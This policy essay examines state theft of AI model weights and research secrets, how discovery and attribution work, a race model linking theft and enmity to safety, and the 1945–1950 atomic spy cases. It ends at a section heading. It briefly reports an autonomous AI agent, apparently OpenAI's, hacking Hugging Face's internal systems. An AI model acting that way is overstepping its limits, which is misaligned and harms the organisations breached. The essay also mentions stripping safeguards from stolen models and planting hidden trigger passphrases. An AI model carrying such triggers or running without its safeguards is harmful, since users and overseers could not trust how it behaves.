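# What happens between states when the theft of AI model weights or research secrets is discovered

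## What can be stolen, and why discovery is a separate event

AI espionage is one state's attempt to obtain, without permission, the AI models of another state's companies or the knowledge behind them. The most capable models, usually called frontier models, come mainly from a few American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and American warnings about theft mostly concern China. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said there that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models.

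A successful theft changes what the thief can do. If the victim finds out, the discovery also changes what the victim believes about the thief, and may force the victim's leaders to respond. A state can lose a great deal without knowing it, or react furiously to a loss that turns out to be small. States have caught one another stealing strategic technology since the atomic spies of the 1940s. The consequences have varied widely, and it is not obvious which to expect for AI.

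### Weights, research secrets and distillation

An AI model consists, for practical purposes, of its weights, a long list of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, describes the result as amounting to a single computer file. Someone who copies that file is in much the same position as the developer, without having paid for the training. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would handle AI threats, makes a more careful claim, borrowed from the research institute RAND, that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

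Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also cannot get the copy back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, explains why in the case of models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Websites can take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep, alter and share them. The same holds for stolen weights, and the report adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards without facing the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. This matters for diplomacy because, although a state can return a seized ship, the victim of a weight theft has no obvious way to check a promise that every copy has been deleted.

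A thief needs more than the file. Running a large model takes many advanced chips, and serving more users takes more of them. The thief also needs engineers who can get an unfamiliar system working, and receives no updates, so the copy falls behind the developer's newer models. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short personal post that its author calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Chips may be less of an obstacle for a state that wants the model for its own use. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that Chinese developers could get around US limits on chip exports by using a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, though these would probably be less capable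 than the original.

Research secrets include unpublished methods, code, chip designs and the practical know-how of the people who build models. They help a thief build new models beyond the one finished model that stolen weights provide. Stealing weights does not automatically give a thief these secrets because, as Banerjee notes, weights reveal a model's architecture, meaning its internal layout, but little about how the developer trained it.

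Secrets can also leak by more routes than a file can. An engineer who changes employers takes some of them along. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting, cites a warning from the British security service MI5. According to the warning, a research institution with links to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it. The criminal case against a Google engineer, over about 2,000 pages of confidential documents, also concerned research secrets.

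Know-how has had some protection from theft because so much of it is in people's heads. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), a Georgetown University researcher's testimony to a US congressional commission, gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. These machines are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience. Lohn expects this protection to weaken because companies are now digitizing their working knowledge so that AI systems can use it, which exposes more of it to hackers.

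Distillation requires no break-in. A developer asks someone else's model a very large number of questions and trains a "student" model to imitate the answers. The student only imitates the original, because the developer never obtains the weights. Companies commonly distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's is contentious. Lohn considers US law on this unsettled, and is not certain that the practice violates the main computer-crime statute, the digital copyright statute or the law on economic espionage. American companies and officials have nonetheless accused Chinese firms of it, often describing it as theft, so these accusations are easy to mistake for reports of stolen weights.

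### Why a state would steal AI

Lohn testified in April 2026 that China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, but that this was changing. The best models have begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos, was not open to the public at the time. A state that cannot buy or test such a model has to steal it to learn what it can do. The companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, which would be worth stealing even without the model.

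Unreleased models also tempt thieves because developers can use them to speed up their own research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging state that stole it could speed up its own laboratories by as much, and might then overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks a model that gives no such boost may not be worth stealing, partly because freely downloadable models trail the frontier by so little. Bengio and colleagues put that gap at less than a year on prominent tests.

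In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Still, a service that regards foreign models as a danger to its country's infrastructure has a defensive motive to examine them, whatever their commercial value.

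Some incentives weigh against theft. Lohn argues that American firms want the most capable system almost regardless of cost, while Chinese firms want reach and offer free models that are good enough for many uses. China blocks American AI services, and by April 2026 it had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. Its leaders also have grounds to worry that a foreign model, even a stolen one, might contain its makers' political views or hidden triggers. Mahmood (2026), who works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told a House committee that same month that China is short of capital, talent and chips, and so must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. That plausibly explains why Chinese firms would take what they can get, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing most wants the weights of the best American model. Lohn's doubts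 on that point seem well founded.

### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have surfaced in the year since.

Intruders have taken things other than weights from AI companies. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of system design, according to The Cipher Brief. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, reported in July that an intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials but had apparently not tampered with the public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a firm that supplies AI systems to other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing information, datasets and "other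 AI-related data" among the losses. The last phrase is vague, but the article doesn't mention weights, and the suspects were after money.

A clean public record is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a theft enters the record only if somebody notices it, confirms it and chooses to publish it. A competent intelligence service would try to avoid being noticed. Security specialists have assumed for some time that a determined state could succeed. In 2024 RAND examined what it would take to protect weights against attackers of different strengths and called for much greater investment, starting immediately. According to the summary in *Certified Safe*, RAND found that even large investments might not stop the best-resourced states.

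Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) built on that study and shifted the emphasis in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. Several of the paper's authors disclose a conflict of interest because they work for firms that sell AI security services, though a government deterrence strategy is not obviously something such firms would sell.

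Deterrence depends on discovery because a government cannot punish a theft it has not noticed or cannot attribute to anyone. In mid-2026 the United States was poorly equipped to detect and attribute such thefts. Defense One reports that the White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its orders on quantum technology.

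### Four events in one story

Espionage usually reaches the public as a single piece of news, but it may involve four events, sometimes years apart: the theft, the victim's private discovery of it, a private accusation by one government against the other, and a public accusation.

A state can stop at any of these stages. The thief hopes nothing will follow the theft, so it has a reason to use stolen weights quietly. Offering the model to the public would be risky because, as Banerjee suggests, a developer could train its models to respond to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on a suspicious rival product. A government that has discovered a theft may also prefer silence, which protects the source who revealed the theft and leaves open the option of watching the thief or feeding it false material. The government can also complain in private, demanding that the spying stop or threatening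 consequences while both sets of leaders still have room to back down.

That room shrinks once the accusation is public. Publicity warns other targets and may win allies' support, but it also invites a denial and makes the matter harder to drop. The US government accepted those drawbacks in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation that named six Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

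The direct victim of AI theft is normally a company, which may know of the theft before its government does and may hesitate to report it for fear of alarming customers and investors. Lohn found the existing state laws on reporting such incidents generic, and suggested that CISA might at least be able to make AI firms report breaches. Even in an ordinary criminal case, disclosure happens in stages. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October, and one of its customers, the software company Notion, says it heard of the incident on 2 November. According to Greig, an updated public notice followed a week later. Governments do not fully control the timing of disclosure either. If an employee or a journalist publishes first, leaders have to react to a discovery they might have kept secret.

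### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution means saying who carried out an operation. In technical attribution, investigators compare code, servers, accounts and working habits with those of known groups, and reach a conclusion with some degree of confidence. This can happen well after discovery. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion in July 2026, it described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. Days later OpenAI said the system was its own, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Until then, an observer could have wrongly suspected a foreign government.

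Legal attribution can mean charging named individuals, which requires evidence that prosecutors are willing to show in court, or arguing that another state is responsible under international law. The usual reference for state responsibility is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under them, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. That link can be hard to prove. According to The Korea Daily, Chinese services rely on businesspeople and private citizens as well as professional officers, and a court or foreign ministry would have to establish who was directing whom.

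Political attribution is a government's decision to publicly blame another state. It requires no court and no particular standard of proof, so a government may make an accusation on evidence that would fail at trial. It may also have strong technical evidence and stay silent because it wants a trade deal or does not want to expose an informant.

### Spying that states expect

No treaty bans espionage in peacetime, and most international lawyers find no general ban in customary law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. Spying is a crime under domestic law almost everywhere, including in countries that practise it abroad. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, holds that cyber espionage by a state is not unlawful in itself, although the method used may be.

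States disagree about how far sovereignty restricts hacking into another state's systems. France said in 2019 that an unauthorised intrusion by a state into French systems may breach its sovereignty, while Britain has maintained since 2018 that sovereignty creates no separate rule of this kind for cyber operations. A government that lost model weights to foreign hackers could prosecute the individuals, but it would therefore have trouble showing that the copying alone violated international law.

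The reaction to spying depends less on law than on what each side assumed about the other. Spying is expected when each side believes the other does it and has already allowed for it. If a Chinese intelligence service reads the emails of American trade negotiators, Washington will be irritated and tighten its security, but it will probably continue the talks, because it had assumed something like this was happening and very likely does the same.

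A shocking exposure is a discovery that changes what the victim believes about the rival's reach, intentions or honesty, or that forces leaders to react in public. Suppose American investigators found the weights of an unreleased model running in a Chinese military data centre, months after Beijing had promised not to target AI companies. Washington would have to lower its estimate of its own lead and would trust Beijing's next promise less.

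Many cases between these examples are uncertain. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in 2015, Lohn recalls, there was hope that China would hack only targets that Americans "deem legitimate" and leave company secrets alone. Lohn is unsure whether even the theft of US government personnel records met that standard. AI companies are harder still to classify. The 2015 understanding protects them as private businesses, but Cilluffo told Congress that any Chinese intelligence officer would now be looking at them.

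## Does a discovered spy make rivals more hostile? The argument and a model

Whether discovering espionage shocks the victim matters partly because hostility may make an AI race more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons from Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project, argues that spying makes a catastrophic AI accident more likely in two ways. It helps the side that is behind catch up, which leaves the leader less time for safety. It also increases hostility, and a side that fears its rival's victory more will take more risks to prevent it. The essay therefore suggests that people who worry about AI accidents have a reason to oppose espionage even if they don't care which side wins.

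The claim about the lead is fairly safe. Spies can do little for a side that is already ahead in everything, and one that is behind can gain ground without stealing a complete model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. The claim about enmity has less support. The essay's main example is the exposure of an atomic spy in 1946, which may have made governments less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control. This is weak evidence for the essay's broader claim that the effect comes from the nature of espionage and would probably recur with AI.

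### Is the outrage real?

A commenter on the essay asks why spying should increase enmity. The commenter argues that even allies spy on one another when the stakes are high, and that a government that catches a spy is probably running spies of its own. Governments have "a whole ritual of talking about being upset", the commenter writes, and companies get angry about industrial espionage without obviously competing any harder afterwards. In a race for very powerful AI, the commenter thinks spying would matter little because most of the hostility would come from each side wanting to own the results, or believing that an AI built by the other would be a disaster.

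A commenter in the thread accepts this for expected spying, but not for shocking exposures. The commenter argues that finding an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive post probably increases enmity a lot, though how much depends on the government, the strategic situation and the details of the case.

This claim is much narrower than the essay's, since it implies that many exposures will have little effect. It also leaves the commenter's point about the prize unanswered. If two sides already dread each other's victory, a scandal may not make things much worse. How much worse depends on how enmity turns into risk, which the essay uses a mathematical model to describe.

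### The race model

The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team starts with some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

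A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. Everyone receives 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who generalize the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), explain that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing this particular race would badly harm a state's security. Newer models have the same basic structure. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, a player who loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

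Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The gap between them is the lead. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful the laggard will overtake it by cutting corners. To overtake, the laggard must set its own safety below the leader's by slightly more than the lead. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of just under s − lead. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, an outcome the laggard values at 1 − e. The laggard is therefore tempted to overtake whenever

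s − lead > (1 − e) × s,

which simplifies to s > lead / e. At any safety level above lead / e the leader loses the race, and at any level below it the leader runs a needless risk. Since safety cannot exceed 1,

leader's safety = min(1, lead / e).

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues in the limiting case of their model where the higher score always wins.

### A theft and its discovery in numbers

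Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured leads or enmity on these scales. The leader's safety is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The laggard has no reason to overtake, because it would have to lower its safety below 0.4 to do so. Overtaking would then be worth less than 0.4 to it, while staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

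Now the laggard steals something that halves the lead to 0.2. If the leader stayed at 0.8, the laggard could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.6, so the leader has to cut its own to 0.4. If discovery of the theft then raises enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety falls again, to 0.25.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
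| Theft, leader unaware | 0.2 | 0.5 | just under 0.6 | just over 40% |
| Theft known, enmity unchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Theft known, enmity raised | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Enmity raised, nothing stolen | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Theft known, enmity raised, lead partly restored | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Greater enmity does harm even when the thief gets nothing. A failed break-in or a false accusation would cut safety from 0.8 to 0.5 if it raised enmity by the same amount. Discovery can also do some good, because the victim can shut the spies out and rebuild its lead, provided that nobody steals the next model. In the example, a lead of 0.32 would cancel the effect of the extra enmity. Returning to the original safety of 0.8 would take a lead of 0.64, far more than the leader originally had. The essay also warns that tighter security can do harm, because secrecy may make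 it harder to understand what AI systems are doing, and measures against spies may drive scientists out of the more conscientious projects.

The published model assumes that both teams know the size of the lead, but it can be extended to a leader that has not noticed the theft. That leader keeps its safety level at 0.8, and the thief overtakes it with a level just under 0.6. The leader loses the race, but a disaster is less likely than if it had learned that its lead had shrunk and cut safety to stay ahead. By this logic, discovering a theft can add danger even before anyone gets angry.

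The formula also partly supports the commenter's point about the prize. With a lead of 0.2, an increase in enmity from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 60%, while an increase from 0.8 to 1 raises it only from 75% to 80%. In this model, a scandal therefore adds little risk between bitter enemies and does most of its damage between rivals who had been on tolerable terms. If the lead is still larger than enmity after the theft and the scandal, safety does not change.

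Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which obscures whose enmity matters after a spy scandal. In the derivation, the leader's safety depends only on the laggard's enmity, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. But when a laggard's spies are exposed, it is the leader who is angered. American fury over a Chinese theft would not, by itself, lower American safety in this model. It would if Washington retaliated, for instance with harsher export controls, and Beijing came to fear an American victory more as a result. The example above assumes that the hostility spreads in this way. A government that kept the discovery secret, or responded mildly, might avoid that part of the damage.

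### How far the lead argument holds

In at least one model, a narrower lead can reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyzes when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. When the two sides are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard is willing to gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In that situation, a successful theft could make an accident less likely. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* discusses an earlier version of this work and argues that the extra enmity from spying would outweigh the benefit, but this is a guess because the essay estimates neither effect.

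There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The study found no difference in players' caution between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though the researchers had expected more caution at 90%. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

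Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to choose it more when behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and the link with being behind was the statistically weaker of the two. The game involved no spying or enmity, and each player's risk fell on that player alone, whereas an AI disaster would hit both sides. The experiment gives some reason to think that one rival's bad conduct can lead the other to behave badly too, but it did not test whether theft has that effect.

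### Does knowing more about a rival calm or alarm?

Besides stealing weights or research secrets, spies tell their employers how far the rival has got. Armstrong and colleagues reached the surprising conclusion that such knowledge can increase the danger. They compared races in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. In their formulas, µ is the top of the range of possible capabilities. When µ is high, ability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

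With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows even its own capability, about 33% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. But with enmity at 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is higher when capabilities are private (about 56%) than when they are public (42%). Complete ignorance remains the safest condition, but governments usually have some idea of their own strength.

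Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reversal is more common than the original model suggests. They added luck, so the team with the higher score will probably win but may not. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, and knowing the true gap mostly discourages teams with no hope of catching up from taking risks. Public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when small leads were decisive. They treat effective espionage as one way capabilities become public, so their result applies to spying. Whether it is reassuring for AI depends on whether a lead of a few months would decide the race, which nobody knows.

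The usual argument for intelligence-gathering is that it ends frightened guesswork. The commenter on the essay also argues that, without spying, the leader in a race cannot know it is ahead, so it has to assume that its rival is at least level and that it has no time to spare for safety. The best example in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the estimates were wrong and that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

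Even so, the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the buildup came after the guesswork had ended, so the case is better evidence that ignorance can start a race than that accurate information can stop it. The same paper also describes a case in which knowledge of a rival's progress accelerated a race. The American government had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and was in no great hurry until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch left no doubt about Soviet ability, and the United States sped up its own program and put a satellite in orbit four months later.

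Information can also help rivals hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady pace. The firms can keep to the pace of safety research if each expects the other to respond to cheating by racing at once. Hidden progress weakens this arrangement, because a cheater can build a lead before its rival notices. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay before new capabilities become visible is short enough. When the risk is very low, the firms race whatever the delay, and when it is high enough, restraint can hold however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

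On this reasoning, a spy who reported on a rival's unreleased models could make restraint easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies partly on intelligence-gathering for the same reason. According to its notes, without a credible threat of detection, each party may fear the others will cheat.

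The two arguments are largely compatible, because knowledge of a rival's progress can alarm a state that is deciding how hard to race and reassure one that has agreed not to. The reply in the comment thread distinguishes a project's achievements from its techniques. States could know how capable each other's models are while keeping their methods secret. Theft of the methods would then shrink the lead and increase hostility without resolving any uncertainty about capabilities. The commenter asks how anyone would arrange "honest and credible disclosure" of achievements, but nobody answers. Spying could substitute for disclosure, but it is a poor substitute once discovered, because a government that finds a foreign agent inside an AI company cannot easily tell whether the agent came to check on progress or to copy the weights, and will probably assume the latter.

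### What the model omits

Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race in which the teams choose once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, in discussing earlier work, that coordination over time does not arise in a static race like this. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a theft and later relent, or overlook one because they want something else next year. Repeated dealings can also deepen a quarrel, since others are less likely to believe a state that has already broken a promise.

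The teams in the model also cannot bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such pacts can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. Theft could prevent one, because a laggard that has already taken the discoveries has less reason to accept limits in exchange for them. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that keeping capabilities secret may reduce risk in some races but can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

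The model also leaves out alliances. It allows for more than two teams, and the risk usually falls when there are fewer of them, so a theft that led friendly countries to merge their projects might make the race safer. But an ally might equally respond to a leak by shutting its partners out. Domestic politics is missing too, because each team is a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. A president who would rather not respond to a theft may face demands to retaliate from the legislature, the press and the company that was robbed, and the model can't represent a leader who retaliates without becoming more hostile.

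Finally, a team in the model can respond to a rival only by adjusting its own safety. The commenter objects that a state which believed its survival was at stake might restrict the rival's supplies, sabotage its work or go to war, and that a model which omits even one such move "may fail catastrophically". Someone replied in the thread that this degree of doubt is excessive, since it would rule out almost any prediction about the future. The objection is still a good reason to use the percentages above as an aid to following the argument, and to look to real cases of discovered spying for evidence of how governments react.

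## The atomic spies, 1945 to 1950

Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project became public in February 1946, while Congress was writing a law on atomic energy, and again in February 1950, just after President Harry Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb. People have since blamed the spies for the law, the hydrogen bomb decision and several other things, so it is important to get the dates right.

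### Gouzenko and Fuchs

On the night of 5 September 1945, three days after Japan formally surrendered, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left with more than 100 secret documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada. One of its members was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the bomb project's Montreal laboratory. According to CrimeReads, the FBI informed Truman on 12 September, and Moscow learned of the defection almost at once through Kim Philby, a senior British counterintelligence officer who was a Soviet agent. The public did not learn of the discovery for five months.

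During those months the discovery did little visible harm to diplomacy. In November Truman met the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, in Washington. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* notes that all three already knew about the ring. They still called for a United Nations commission to bring atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union supported its creation in January 1946.

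The secret came out on 3 February, when the American journalist Drew Pearson broadcast it on the radio. Some historians think British officials arranged the leak to push Canada into acting. Canada detained suspects and appointed a royal commission. The Soviet government admitted receiving some secret information but called it insignificant. British police arrested Nunn May in March. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to ten years' hard labour and left prison in 1952, according to the Nuclear Museum.

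Klaus Fuchs did far more damage. He had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, worked from 1944 at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and later became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. In a programme known as Venona, American codebreakers found clues in old Soviet intelligence cables that led investigators to Fuchs, who signed a confession on 27 January 1950. According to History Today's *Atom Spy Klaus Fuchs Jailed*, he was arrested on 2 February and tried on 1 March, in a hearing that took less than two hours and ended in the maximum sentence of 14 years. The Soviet government denied having heard of him.

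### How much the theft was worth

Nunn May gave the Soviets tiny samples of uranium and information about reactors. Fuchs and Ted Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives crush a plutonium core to start a chain reaction. Getting the design from two people reassured the Soviets that it was not an American trick. A plutonium bomb also suited them because the Western allies had bought up most of the high-quality uranium ore, and the poorer ore that remained was good enough for making plutonium.

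The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, working from Vassiliev's notes on KGB files, estimate that Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material in total. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* compares historians' views of how long the Soviet test would have taken without spying. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 on their own, which implies that spying saved two or three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), leaves open whether it saved any time, because the scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty". A chemist who had worked with Fuchs suggested a saving of one year, in a February 1950 press report held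 in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

The essay leans towards Holloway, for the sensible reason that checking a design is easier than inventing one, but treats the figure as a subjective guess. Soviet engineers also used a public source, the Smyth Report, as a primer. In August 1945 the US government had published this general account of how it made the bomb.

### Hall's argument for a balance

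Hall was 19 when he offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944. According to Vassiliev's notes, he reasoned that nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, so the Soviet Union ought to keep up with the work or it would arrive at the peace conference as "a power subjected to blackmail". Half a century later, after the released Venona cables had exposed him, Hall offered a similar defence. He suggested that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have dropped one on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and that the years of imbalance were more dangerous than the mutual deterrence that followed.

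The Korean War gives this argument some support. In November 1950 Truman said publicly that he did not rule out using atomic weapons there, and Attlee flew to Washington in alarm. Britain hosted American bombers and, as Brown describes, had begun to worry that they would draw Soviet retaliation. That worry was much more serious once the Soviet Union had a bomb. So the Soviet arsenal, though still tiny, may have encouraged restraint in Washington by making Britain anxious.

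The Korean War is also the best argument against Hall. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev write that Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, and agreed in 1950 partly because he thought, wrongly, that the Soviet bomb would keep the Americans out. Stalin had other reasons, including the communist victory in China, but if the bomb influenced him at all, a more even nuclear balance helped to start a war. Hall's example of China is also doubtful, because the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after Nagasaki and did not use them to stop the Chinese communists from winning.

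Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so they changed the balance only from 1949 until then. On that estimate, Hall deserves neither credit for decades of deterrence nor blame for the whole arms race. He was also not quite the neutral balancer he later described, since in 1944 he called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing".

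### The law and the plan of 1946

The arguments about Korea concern the effects of the theft itself, which would have been much the same if nobody had discovered it. The discovery's first effect may have been on the Atomic Energy Act, usually known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed it in August 1946, and it ended most nuclear sharing with Britain, the ally that had helped build the bomb.

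McMahon's original bill was much more open. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Liminal 1946* (2013) that it looked like something the scientists would have drafted. Hearings were still under way when the Gouzenko story broke, and the news strengthened those who wanted military control of atomic secrets. It also embarrassed scientists who favoured international exchange, because Nunn May defended his spying as a social responsibility, in terms much like theirs. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". The final act allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, a category that covered civilian as well as military information.

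But the Americans had begun withholding information from Britain long before. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, said that the Americans deliberately kept British scientists out of the plutonium plant at Hanford during the war (*R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, Johnson, 1989). In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, insisted on limiting the exchange of engineering data. By April 1946, four months before the act, Britain was complaining that it could not get the information it needed for its own plants.

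Arneson's official history of the quarrel, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, gives the American reasons and does not mention spies. A plutonium reactor in Britain would be badly exposed in a future war, and a new agreement would have to go on the UN's public register, which might disrupt the talks on international control. Truman told Attlee that the "full and effective cooperation" they had both agreed to in November covered only basic science.

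Congress was not consciously punishing Britain either. Arneson recalled that the congressional committee on atomic energy learned of the wartime agreement with Britain only in May 1947, and that several members walked out in anger. The exposure of the spies probably made the law stricter than it would have been. That mattered later because a president could have reversed a policy of withholding information, but only Congress could change the act.

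The discovery is a much weaker explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. Under the plan, an international agency would have owned and run uranium mines, enrichment plants and other dangerous facilities, and the United States would then have scrapped its bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed the original version in March 1946, a month after the spy ring became public. Bernard Baruch presented his own version to the United Nations in June, when Nunn May was already in prison. The United States was still offering to give up its monopoly after the theft was discovered, and the Soviet Union rejected the offer.

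Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the plan in July, both as a whole and in its separate parts. Arneson, who served in the American delegation, thought Moscow would never have accepted any plan that opened its territory to inspectors. He cited Nikita Khrushchev's later admission that inspection would have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was. Baruch had added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviets stressed this rule in their objections, but Arneson did not believe dropping it would have saved the plan.

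The spy scandal may have made the American offer less generous. The theft itself could have mattered more, since the Soviet government already had the design of the bomb and was building one, and so had less to gain from waiting for an international agency to share the technology. Talks at the UN continued for years. Russell (1950), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, records Western delegates preparing for a meeting on 19 January 1950 without knowing whether the Soviet delegation would take part. The Soviet delegation withdrew that day in protest at the presence of Nationalist China, eight days before Fuchs signed his confession.

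Amy Knight's *How the Cold War Began* (2005) makes a broader claim, that Gouzenko's defection ended Western complacency about the Soviet Union. The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Started the Cold War* finds this convincing. It may well be true of public opinion, but the governments had known about the defection for months and kept negotiating. Brown attributes the anxiety about communism in the late 1940s mainly to Soviet behaviour in Europe, with the spy stories dramatizing it.

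### The hydrogen bomb

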